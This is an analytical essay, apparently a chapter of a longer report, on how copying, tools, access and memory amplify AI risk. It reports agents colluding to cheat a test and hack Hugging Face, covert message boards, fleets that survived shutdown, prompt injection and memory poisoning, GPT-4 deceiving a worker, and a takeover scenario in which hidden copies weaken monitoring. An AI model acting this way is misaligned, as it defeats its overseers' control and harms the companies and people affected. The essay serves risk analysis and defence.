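These reasons are mostly about passing the test. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible in the required way, and most of the agents on the board had such tasks. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports OpenAI's conclusion that these tasks appear to have led the models to cheat. A general method of cheating would have helped all of them, so each had a reason to work on it with the others.

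Training had also prepared the agents to co-operate. Cotra said on the podcast that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate through an approved tool, and that training may also have rewarded them for using improvised message boards. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes agents communicating in unexpected ways as early as May. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune he was "not so surprised" that the agents had colluded, because agent collaboration was a trend in the industry.

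The incident is therefore strong evidence that copies can coordinate on a large scale without anyone planning it. It is much weaker evidence that they share a wish for power, because the agents had a common incentive to pass a test and paid little attention to people. They also shared a mistaken belief that OpenAI had used a certain check in the grading, so hundreds of agents spent days on a problem that didn't exist.

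That is only partly reassuring, because two thirds of the 100 agents were interested in infrastructure or login details, which are useful for almost any goal. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport questions the alarming language used about the incident and remarks that a swarm somehow sounds scarier than a single entity. Such words should be used carefully, but calmer ones wouldn't change how many agents took part.

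### Cotra's more alarmed reading

Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, compares the incident with the cheating publicly known six months earlier, when single agents typically altered tests or opened files they weren't supposed to see. Relative to that baseline, the incident feels to Cotra "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure is a judgement about how far agents' behaviour has moved in scale, co-operation, ambition and deceptiveness, not a probability of takeover.

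Cotra thinks another jump of this size could lead agents to maintain a hidden group of copies inside an AI company. In August 2026, Cotra expected that leading agents would probably be able to do this within six months. The hidden group could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed more work to AI, the group might gain control of how the company developed later systems. If governments and armies had come to depend on those systems, the group could seize power.

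Cotra argues on the podcast that the agents that worked together to fool an automated grader might easily have done the same to fool people. They chose their projects after reading about how the test was graded, so they might have tried to deceive people if they had read that people would check their work. That seems right, since few of them let ethical concerns stop them.

The argument is weaker in the step from a week of cheating to a lasting group. An agent that wants to pass a test has no obvious use for hidden copies a year later. Cotra suggests that agents might start new agents with instructions to help them cheat, and that the new group's aims could then evolve towards keeping the group going. This is possible, but the July agents didn't do it, so it's hard to know whether the incident was halfway to a takeover or much less. The route also relies on newer and more skilled models joining,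 not on copying alone.

### Copies that outlast a shutdown

Copying can also make a system harder to switch off. If defenders have a 99% chance of finding and removing any one copy, and their failures are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 copies in separate places survives. A surviving copy that has the weights and enough chips could start more. Copies that all rely on the same stolen login are much easier to remove, because revoking it stops them all. A large model also needs expensive hardware, which limits where a copy can run undetected.

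Patel cites Hugging Face's finding that the agents had set up a self-restarting fleet on 11 of its machines, so the company had to wipe and rebuild one of its main computing clusters. Cotra believes the agents couldn't launch new copies of themselves that week because they lacked the permissions.

Work can also continue after the copies that started it have stopped running. On July 19, agents running a different model found the old messages and built on them. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that two later generations of agents took over the effort and operated undetected for weeks. Deleting the messages may not be enough to prevent this, because a model can recreate a habit it learned in training without them. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on July 6, and agents launched the next day had begun communicating again by July 8.

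In 2025, Sid Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on the separate steps of copying themselves to other computers. The models managed many of the steps but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. AI has improved a great deal since then, so current models can probably do more.

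## What tools and access add

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face the day after one of them found working login details. Those details almost immediately changed what the agents could do, without making them any more skilled.

### How a tool call works

A language model only produces text, so other software has to carry out anything else. Suppose a copy that handles payments for a bank has to check whether the bank has already paid an invoice. The scaffold first puts a description of each available tool into the context window. The model writes a request in an agreed format, naming the payments database and the invoice number, and then stops. The scaffold checks whether this copy may search the database and, if so, runs the search. It adds the result to the context window as text, and the model continues, perhaps with another request. A long job can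 take hundreds of these rounds.

The model has no direct access to the database, so the scaffold can refuse a request, or hold it until a person approves, whatever the model wrote. The text that comes back is the weak point, because it enters the same context window as the user's instructions, and a model may treat a sentence in a stranger's email as an order. An outsider can then use the agent's access. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison warned against giving one agent private data, material from strangers and a way to send information out, because an outsider could use that combination to steal the data. Taking away any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

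### Thinking, acting and permissions

Calculators, search engines, programming tools and proof checkers help a model reach better answers. For example, a model that might make a mistake multiplying two eight-digit numbers can use a calculator. Email accounts, payment systems, laboratory equipment, robots and weapons let a model change things outside the conversation. Permissions determine what it can do with each tool. Depending on its permissions, a model with an email tool might only be able to write drafts, or it might be able to send messages within the company or to anyone in the world.

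Some tools can help a model both think and act. Code run on an isolated computer only helps the model think, but code run on a computer connected to a company's network can delete the company's files. Computer use, in which a model works through a screen, mouse and keyboard, makes the two kinds of tools even harder to separate. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, explains that GPT-6 Astra can work across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop applications without developers building a separate connection to each. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Any program with a screen interface is now a possible tool, so the accounts an agent can log in to are the best guide to what it can do.

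### The compute-equivalent gain

To measure what a thinking tool adds, researchers can test a model with and without it. But ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten extra points on a test of facts aren't comparable. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such gains into a common unit. Take a model whose training used an amount of computation C, and measure its score with the tool. Then estimate C′, the training computation that a model without the tool would need to reach the same score:

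compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Toolformer, a small model that could call a calculator, a search engine and three other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. Training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation, so the tools helped as much as increasing training computation more than 20-fold. The table lists this result and three others.

| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Running cost |
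|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's five tools | over 20 | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| A web browser (WebGPT) | over 13 | about 0.01% | unchanged |
| An agent scaffold (LATS) | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 | about 0.05% | 200 times |

Davidson and colleagues concluded that many people who could never afford to train a leading model could still make one considerably more capable. That remains true, but their figures are out of date because they come from other researchers' published results on models that are now very old. Most of the figures are also lower bounds. The measure can also overstate an improvement, because a gain on one kind of task may not carry over to others. For example, one method of training models to follow instructions produced a gain of over 3,900 on that task but none on many other language tests.

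The measure doesn't work at all for tools that take actions. No amount of training would let a model with no connection to a bank make a payment, so C′ doesn't exist in that case. Developers now train models to use tools from the start, which makes a model without tools an odd baseline. Most newer studies instead run one model with different scaffolds and compare the scores.

### ARC-AGI-3, one model under two setups

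The best-known comparison of this kind uses ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation that puts a model into simple two-dimensional games without explaining the rules or the goal. The test compares the number of actions the model needs with the number people need. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with an adapted one (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

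ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report on the previous version of the model, describes the two setups. Under the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and summarizes long conversations to shorten them, which OpenAI calls compaction. The adaptation gave the model no calculator, search engine or programming tool, so the 30 points come from better use of memory.

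ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, five of which appear here.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapted setup with reasoning switched off beat the standard setup with maximum reasoning by 34 points. With reasoning off, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain at that level probably came from how the setup kept the record of the game. This is a guess, because ARC Prize reports only the combined effect of the two changes.

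GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in July, and OpenAI found a problem with the official test setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the number of output tokens to a sixth.

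The Decoder reported that ARC Prize defended its standard setup as the fairest way to compare models. ARC Prize now publishes both the standard and adapted scores. The choice of setup affects which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with about 80%, but ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't separate the setups, lists it at 97.7%, behind GPT-6.2 Astra's 100%. The adapted score is the better guide to danger, because anyone who puts a model to serious use will choose the setup in which it works best.

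When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code, it wrote its own software for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route finder, then programs to handle combat and predict patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. Tools helped weaker models too. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the winner of the contest's first milestone prize was a small open model that played by writing and running Python programs.

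*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, that tested ideas about each game and saved confirmed rules and useful programs in files. It scored 75.6% on the contest's public leaderboard with one graphics card and no internet access. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open model, scored under 6% in ARC Prize's own tests that autumn. The gap can't all be due to tools, because the models and games differed and one of Frieder's selected entries used weights that had been trained further. Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than any single component.

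### Cyberattacks

In 2025, Brian Singer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested AI agents' ability to attack ten simulated company networks of 25 to 50 computers, with and without Incalmo, software that translates a model's general instructions into exact commands. Without Incalmo, even the larger models failed to complete an attack on any network. With it, smaller models completed attacks on five of the ten. The models had evidently understood roughly what to do but kept getting the details wrong, so Incalmo helped more than a larger model did.

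Later that year, Justin Lin and colleagues tested agents, with permission, on a real university network of about 8,000 computers, alongside ten security professionals. Their scaffold, ARTEMIS, found nine genuine flaws and came second overall. Existing scaffolds such as OpenAI's Codex did worse than most of the people. The setups didn't all use the same models, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of scaffolds. ARTEMIS also struggled with programs that needed a mouse and a screen. That weakness has probably shrunk a lot, because models are now much better at computer use.

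Attackers have done the same thing outside the laboratory. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had connected Claude to ordinary security-testing tools and used it to attack about 30 organizations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions in each campaign. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported login details that didn't work. The tools were mostly standard ones that any attacker could download, but it was new for a model to operate them for hours with little supervision.

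A good scaffold can bring out ability that a model already has, but skill still matters a great deal because the flaw has to be found first. Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, two tests of attacking software flaws, compared with 78.5% and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Biology

In biology, the results depend heavily on whether the work is done on paper or in a laboratory. In early 2026, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues published a trial in which novices worked on written problems relevant to biological weapons. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices weren't making full use of the models.

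A trial by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, also published in early 2026, took place in a laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted tasks related to making a virus, after being randomly assigned to use either language models from mid-2025 or only the internet. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the group with models and 6.6% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did better on four of the five separate tasks. The pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have been anything from a moderate handicap to a large benefit.

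Current models are far stronger than those tested, so neither trial measures the help available today. But the gap between their results makes sense, because a model can explain a technique very well without giving a beginner steady hands or the experience to notice that a sample looks wrong. Completion rates were also so low in both groups that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect on the whole sequence.

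An automated laboratory removes part of this obstacle. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described connecting GPT-5 to one to make a protein more cheaply. The model designed a batch of experiments, software checked that the equipment could carry them out, robots ran them, and the results went back to the model for the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 different mixtures, the cost was 40% below the previous best. The model was in effect using the laboratory as a tool, with a long wait for each result. People still prepared the materials and loaded the machines, and the task suited automation because robots could run many small tests in parallel. But the project shows that a model can direct laboratory work without a skilled person carrying out each step.

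### Using tools and inventing weapons

Using a tool, such as a laboratory's robots, is different from inventing a dangerous technology, such as a new pathogen, which anyone who gets the design might then use. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* presents the argument that some technologies could threaten humanity, and that AI will hasten their development and put them within more people's reach. In one version, a technology gives small groups enormous destructive power without giving anyone else a defence.

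The main counterargument on the AI Impacts wiki is that AI should also speed up the work of reducing such risks. That is plausible for vaccines and software repairs, but less so where defenders must protect every city from an attacker who needs to hit only one. AI Impacts also acknowledges that many technologies speed up progress, and that AI may be no worse than the others.

Invention depends much more on skill, and it needs little access until someone wants to test or build the result. It is also harder to remedy, because nobody can withdraw a published design, whereas an operator can cancel an agent's login to a laboratory in seconds. An agent could also use an automated laboratory to develop the weapon, in which case access controls would apply at least to the experiments.

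### The objection that software has no body

Software can cause physical damage and disruption without a robot when its victims have already connected their machines to computers. Programs written by people have done this, which weakens a common reason for doubting that AI could do great harm, namely that software has no body. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site by making them spin at damaging speeds. In 2017, NotPetya shut down computers around the world, halted ports and caused damage that the US government estimated at about $10 billion.

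Software can also act through people. In a 2023 safety test, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight to persuade a TaskRabbit freelancer to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Researchers helped it use the site, so this was only a small demonstration. But an agent with a bank account can pay someone to collect a parcel or rent a building, and that person may not know what the errand is for. Robots are improving too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on a robotics test called Ember-0, where the previous best was 20%.

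An AI's lack of a body still limits it, because the people it would rely on for physical work are unreliable. Hong's novices wanted to succeed and had advice from leading models that were months old, yet nearly all failed. A hired worker can refuse, make mistakes or call the police. Power stations, chip factories and data centres also need constant human work, so an AI that depends on them can't easily do without people. People live in many scattered places, so anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction has to explain why the survivors of a global disaster couldn't adapt, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out. An AI's lack of a body therefore protects people only weakly against catastrophe in general but, for now, fairly well against extinction.

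### Where access matters more than skill

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of breaking into a power company's control system, and a 50% chance of causing a blackout once inside. Its overall chance of causing a blackout is 1%. If greater skill doubled both numbers, the overall chance would be 4%. If the company instead gave the agent an account with full control, the overall chance would be 50% with no change in skill.

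Access matters most for gradual handover and for misaligned systems already in use, because in both cases it comes from users, who have good reasons to grant it. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that by May 2026 about a quarter of sampled individual users of Codex, its coding agent, had given it at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. These estimates are rough because a language model made them. Within OpenAI, the heaviest 1% of users regularly ran over 60 hours of agent work a day, spread across many agents. Nobody can approve every tool call at that rate, so users in practice choose between setting narrow permissions in advance and granting broad ones for convenience.

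Access matters much less when an attacker can work privately, such as when searching a published program for flaws. Success then depends on skill, speed and the number of AI copies until the attacker needs to reach a victim.

### Restricting access

Limiting an agent's permissions works even when no one knows what the model is aiming at. If an agent can view a bank's payments but not make them, it can't transfer money directly, whether it has a hidden aim, is fooled by a forged email or makes a mistake. An operator can also make the agent's login expire when the task ends, or give it a copy of the data so that nothing it deletes is lost.

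Training a model to respect limits is a separate, less dependable protection. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test with difficult or impossible tasks to see whether models would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a big improvement, but a model may behave better when a task looks like a test. Reports on GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, are mixed. Mowshowitz quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that it asks for permission before acting in healthcare and insurance tasks, but he also describes "mission creep" as common in everyday use.

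Technical limits fail differently, through gaps the operator hasn't noticed, such as the one that let OpenAI's agents exchange messages in July. A more skilled agent is likely to find more of these gaps, so a restriction that works on one model may not work on the next. Tight limits also make agents less useful, and a company that has to approve each request by hand may soon give up and approve everything.

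An attacker who runs an open model on their own computers decides what it may do, so permissions set by the developer offer no protection. The checks then have to be at the services the attacker needs to use. A bank can demand a second approval for large transfers, and a company that makes DNA to order can check both the customer and the sequence. A laboratory that accepts experiments over the internet can check the customer and the experiment before its robots start work. These checks apply to people as well as to AI, and the customer's cleverness matters only if it helps to deceive the checker.

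## What larger working memory adds

A bank that checks each transfer separately may miss a thief who takes money in 50 small payments over two months. The thief needs memory to keep track of the payments, and the bank needs it to compare them and notice the pattern.

An AI agent has three kinds of memory: the knowledge in its weights, the text in its context window, and the notes, files and databases that its scaffold keeps between sessions. People can read and edit the context window and the stored files, but nobody can reliably read a model's knowledge from its weights.

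### How big the window is

In a 2001 review, the psychologist Nelson Cowan put the capacity of human working memory at about four items. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists that model's context window as one million tokens. That is about 750,000 words, which is longer than *War and Peace* and would take an average adult over 50 hours to read. A few models have larger advertised windows, such as Llama 4 Scout, which Meta announced in 2025 with a window of ten million tokens.

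The figure of 250,000 overstates how much larger Claude's working memory is than a person's. Cowan's items are chunks of any size, so a chess master can remember half a dozen pieces as one familiar formation. Having text in the window is also more like having a book open on the desk than having its contents in mind, because the model can consult any page but may fail to connect two of them. And people learn lasting lessons from what passes through their working memory, while a copy loses whatever leaves its window unless it has been saved.

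### Nominal and usable length

The simplest way to test a long context window is to hide one sentence in a long text and ask the model about it. Models can often pass by looking for words that also appear in the question. In 2025 Ali Modarressi and colleagues removed this shortcut in a test called NoLiMa. For example, the text might mention that a character lives beside the Eiffel Tower, while the question is who has been to France. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models tested scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts.

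Losses in newer tests are smaller but still substantial. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev, a model built to choose among fixed options, and two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. All three became less accurate as the text grew and did worst when the evidence was near the middle. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median loss of 10.4 percentage points. Most also invented more answers about things that weren't in the documents.

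| Model | Measure | Shorter text | Longer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct answers on NoLiMa | 99.3% (short texts) | 69.7% (32,000 tokens) |
| Jev | Correct answers on LongBench | 93.5% (4,000–8,000 tokens) | 74.5% (about 20,000 tokens) |
| GLM 4.5 Air | Invented answers | 3.4% (32,000 tokens) | 12.4% (128,000 tokens) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Invented answers | 41.7% (32,000 tokens) | 53.9% (128,000 tokens) |
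| Llama 4 Scout | Invented answers | 44.4% (32,000 tokens) | 52.2% (128,000 tokens) |

Llama 4 Scout was therefore unreliable at little more than 1% of its advertised length.

Length alone doesn't always make a task hard for a model. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash had to link two facts in artificial texts of up to a million characters, or roughly 250,000 tokens, and scored close to 100% at almost every length. But *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its artificial texts at 128,000 tokens and made the questions harder. Several leading models did well on the easier questions, but every model's scores collapsed as the difficulty increased.

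Similar records can also confuse a model without making the text longer. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) surrounded the correct record with others, some of which had almost the same name. When GPT-4.1 made a mistake, it still cited the right record but took the wrong answer from it.

Usable length therefore depends on the task. A model might easily find one named payment among 10,000 but miss the 50 that together amount to a theft. These tests used older models, and the newest ones probably do better on all of them, but a model with a million-token window may still not reason well about a million tokens.

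### Handling text that is too long to read at once

An agent can search a large collection and read only the passages it needs. Usually, software divides the collection into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then converts the question the same way and fetches the closest matches. This takes little compute and works for billions of words, but it can miss a passage whose relevance becomes clear only after the agent has read something else.

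Summarizing older text keeps a long job within the context window, but it loses details, and the agent has to guess which ones it will need later. If each round of summarizing keeps 95% of the important details, only 36% are left after 20 rounds. A good scaffold also saves the original text so that the agent can go back to it.

Another method is to divide the text among several copies. In 2025 Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab at MIT described recursive language models, which store the text outside the context window, write code to inspect it, and pass parts of it to further model calls. The models handled inputs up to about 100 times the length of the window. Dividing the text works well for counting or finding things, but contradictions between two distant pages are harder to find. With 100 parts, there are 4,950 pairs to compare, unless each copy happens to note the right details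 on the first reading.

### Why long tasks need records

If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and never repairs a mistake, it has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without error (0.999^1,000). If it notices and repairs 90% of its mistakes, its chance of finishing with no unrepaired mistakes rises to 90%. It could then attempt a task ten times as long, 10,000 steps, with the same 37% chance of success.

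Records make a mistake much less work to repair, though noticing it still takes skill or a good checker. Suppose an agent tests its work every 100 steps and the test catches every error. When a test fails, the agent repeats only the latest 100 steps if it has saved its last correct version. Otherwise, it starts again from the beginning.

| Length of the job | Average steps needed with saved versions | Average steps needed without them |
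|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 1,100 | 1,800 |
| 10,000 steps | 11,000 | 23 million |

The agent's skill and the test are the same in both columns. Larger working memory changes the longer job from practically impossible to modestly delayed.

Records can also preserve mistakes. If an agent wrongly records that a customer has approved a payment, every later session may rely on that record. An agent without the record might have asked the customer again.

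### How long a task agents can finish

METR usually measures an AI agent's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that the agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, such as 50% or 80%. An agent with a one-week horizon may finish a task of that length much sooner than the expert would.

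METR updated its results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The doubling time is more certain than the task length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), changing how the human completion times were treated changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would change the task length by a factor of 2.3, so a "week" could mean two days or more than two weeks.

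Agents do much worse on companies' everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from internal company data that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google, at 80% reliability. Faisal gives the resulting horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Epoch AI's staff also tried six models on their own work, and none met the standard they expect of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

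#### How much is due to memory?

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. This suggests that better records would help, but accumulating errors can't explain every failure. If OpenAI's agents succeed at 80% of 16-minute tasks and fail at a constant rate, they should complete about 8% of three-hour tasks. But *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they complete 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, so some short tasks must be harder than many long ones. A 16-minute task seldom fills a large context window, so agents more likely fail it because they lack skill, or background knowledge that colleagues have and nobody gave them.

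A statistical study of METR's data supports the same conclusion. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length, possibly because errors accumulate or because longer tasks contain harder steps.

The clearest evidence of memory's effect comes from experiments that change little else. On ARC-AGI-3, better handling of past reasoning and long records raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by about 30 percentage points. *LOCA-bench* (2026) gave agents the same kinds of task with increasing amounts of material. Most models scored above 70% at 8,000 tokens, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 96%, but average accuracy fell quickly as the material grew. When the text no longer fitted, the scaffold cut off the oldest part,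 and the agents had to call their tools again to recover it.

Other tasks need judgement that a larger memory is unlikely to supply. According to Faisal, METR asked models to design tests that its researchers could use, and its staff rejected all the tests. The best attempt, from Claude Opus 5.5, was borderline. By contrast, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Putting a proof into a form that a computer can check is close to ideal work for an agent with good records, because errors show up immediately and finished parts don't have to be redone.

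### What memory could add to a catastrophe

There is very little direct evidence that larger memory makes catastrophe more likely, and the rest of the case is inference. The experiments above measure performance on games, office work and questions about documents. To test the connection, researchers would have to give one model more or less memory and compare how well it carried out a harmful project.

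Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* names memory, speed and superior strategic planning as advantages that together would make an AI dangerous without exotic technology. The AI in this scenario has all public data in memory and perfectly recalls anything it learns later. But the scenario also assumes that the AI wants to make Earth uninhabitable and that safety research has failed. Superior planning is a skill, so the scenario doesn't show how much memory would contribute by itself.

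The strongest reason for concern is that memory lets an agent keep a plan going. Taking over a company's computers without being noticed might take weeks, and the agent would have to remember which accounts it controls, what it has told each person and what it still has to do. Without notes, an agent starting a new session would still have any misaligned aim it learned in training, because that is in the weights, but it would have to rediscover the state of the plan and would probably contradict itself.

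Memory also helps an agent combine scattered information. In 2000 Latanya Sweeney estimated that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code could uniquely identify 87% of Americans. An agent could learn from years of someone's posts where they work, when they travel and whom they trust. It could work out a company's weak points from job advertisements, manuals and leaked emails. Investigators and spies already do this, so memory adds to the risk by making the work cheap enough to repeat for a million people.

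Agents can also share what they learn. Sotala suggested that once one digital mind had mastered a skill, it could share it with all the others. The nearest current equivalent is a shared file of notes. If one copy finds a way around a security check and writes it down, 1,000 others can use it within seconds. Notes convey facts and procedures well but judgement less well. Training a new model on the records might pass on more, but that would improve skill by changing the weights.

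An outsider can also exploit an AI's saved memory. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger used hidden instructions in untrusted material to plant a false memory in ChatGPT. The app then sent the user's later conversations to a server that Rehberger controlled. An ordinary malicious instruction stops working when the conversation ends, but this one carried over into new conversations.

### What memory gives overseers

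Overseers can read the notes too. An agent with a limited context window has to write down much of a long plan, whereas a person planning a crime can keep it all in their head. Investigators could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack largely because the agents had left messages and files. Overseers can also search notes for stolen passwords, correct false entries, or delete all the notes at the end of a job so that the next one starts without them.

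If 1,000 agents each write 2,000 words of notes a day, reading them all would take about 18 people working full time, so companies will need AI monitors. A larger context window helps a monitor compare events that are far apart, such as the 50 small payments. But a monitor can miss evidence in the middle of a long text, and an agent that knew this could hide an incriminating entry among thousands of routine ones.

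Agents may also leave things out of their notes or write them in code. Developers could replace written notes with lists of numbers taken from inside the model, which might be more compact and lose less detail. Other copies of the model could use these lists immediately, but people could not read them directly.

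## How amplifiers speed up AI research

The amplifiers described so far leave an AI's weights unchanged. But an AI company can use many fast, well-equipped copies to work on the next model, which will have different and probably better weights. Bostrom's claim that speed and numbers can eventually lead to higher-quality thought depends on a process like this. Copies can supply research labour but not the computing power for experiments, so the speed of the process depends partly on how much AI research relies on each.

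### The speed explosion

The simplest version of the argument involves only speed. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces it to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and quotes a short version that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and AIs as skilled as those engineers take over the work. The first doubling takes the AIs two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

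2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Mathematically, speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year. Chalmers accepts that physics rules this out but thinks human thought is probably nowhere near the physical limit.

The sum leaves out every step that faster thinking doesn't shorten. If manufacturing each new generation of chips takes six months after the design is ready, ten doublings take about nine years instead of four. Computers would still become a thousand times faster in those nine years, but the time per doubling would level off near six months instead of shrinking toward zero.

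A speed explosion doesn't make any mind more skilled, but it can make improvements in skill arrive sooner. Chalmers treats an intelligence explosion as logically separate, since either could happen without the other, but the two work well together. Suppose each generation needs two years of thinking, measured at the original speed, to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Ten generations would then take just under four years, compared with 20 years if speed stayed the same.

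### The proportionality thesis

The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, arguing that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Chalmers shows that this argument must also assume the proportionality thesis, which holds that any gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 50 generations multiply intelligence by 117. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

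Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle but finds the thesis plausible. As an example, he says that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. It also concerns design ability rather than intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him, but they didn't design computers.

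Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. From 1971 to 2014, chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but their research became 18 times less productive, so they had to spend far more on it. Drug companies won approval for over 40 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. AIs that do research would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make no matter who looks for them.

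These are good reasons to doubt that intelligence will keep growing through many orders of magnitude, but they are much less reassuring about a modest gain. Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. A system somewhat better than the best human researchers might be dangerous if it ran fast and in many copies. Chalmers notes that a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

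Bales and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether the proportionality thesis means anything. Ranking minerals by which one scratches which doesn't show that one is twice as hard as another. If levels of intelligence can likewise only be ranked, "10% more intelligent" has no definite meaning. They still think the thesis is less outlandish than it may seem. One gain in intelligence could take years of trial and error to produce the next, and could do so indirectly, by giving human engineers ideas. The thesis would also have to hold only until AI was far beyond human level. They conclude that neither side has made a fully convincing case.

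### Three imaginary companies

We can ask how much faster research would go without having to measure intelligence. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary AI companies with the same total computing power.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | One week | One year | 50 years |
| Researchers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
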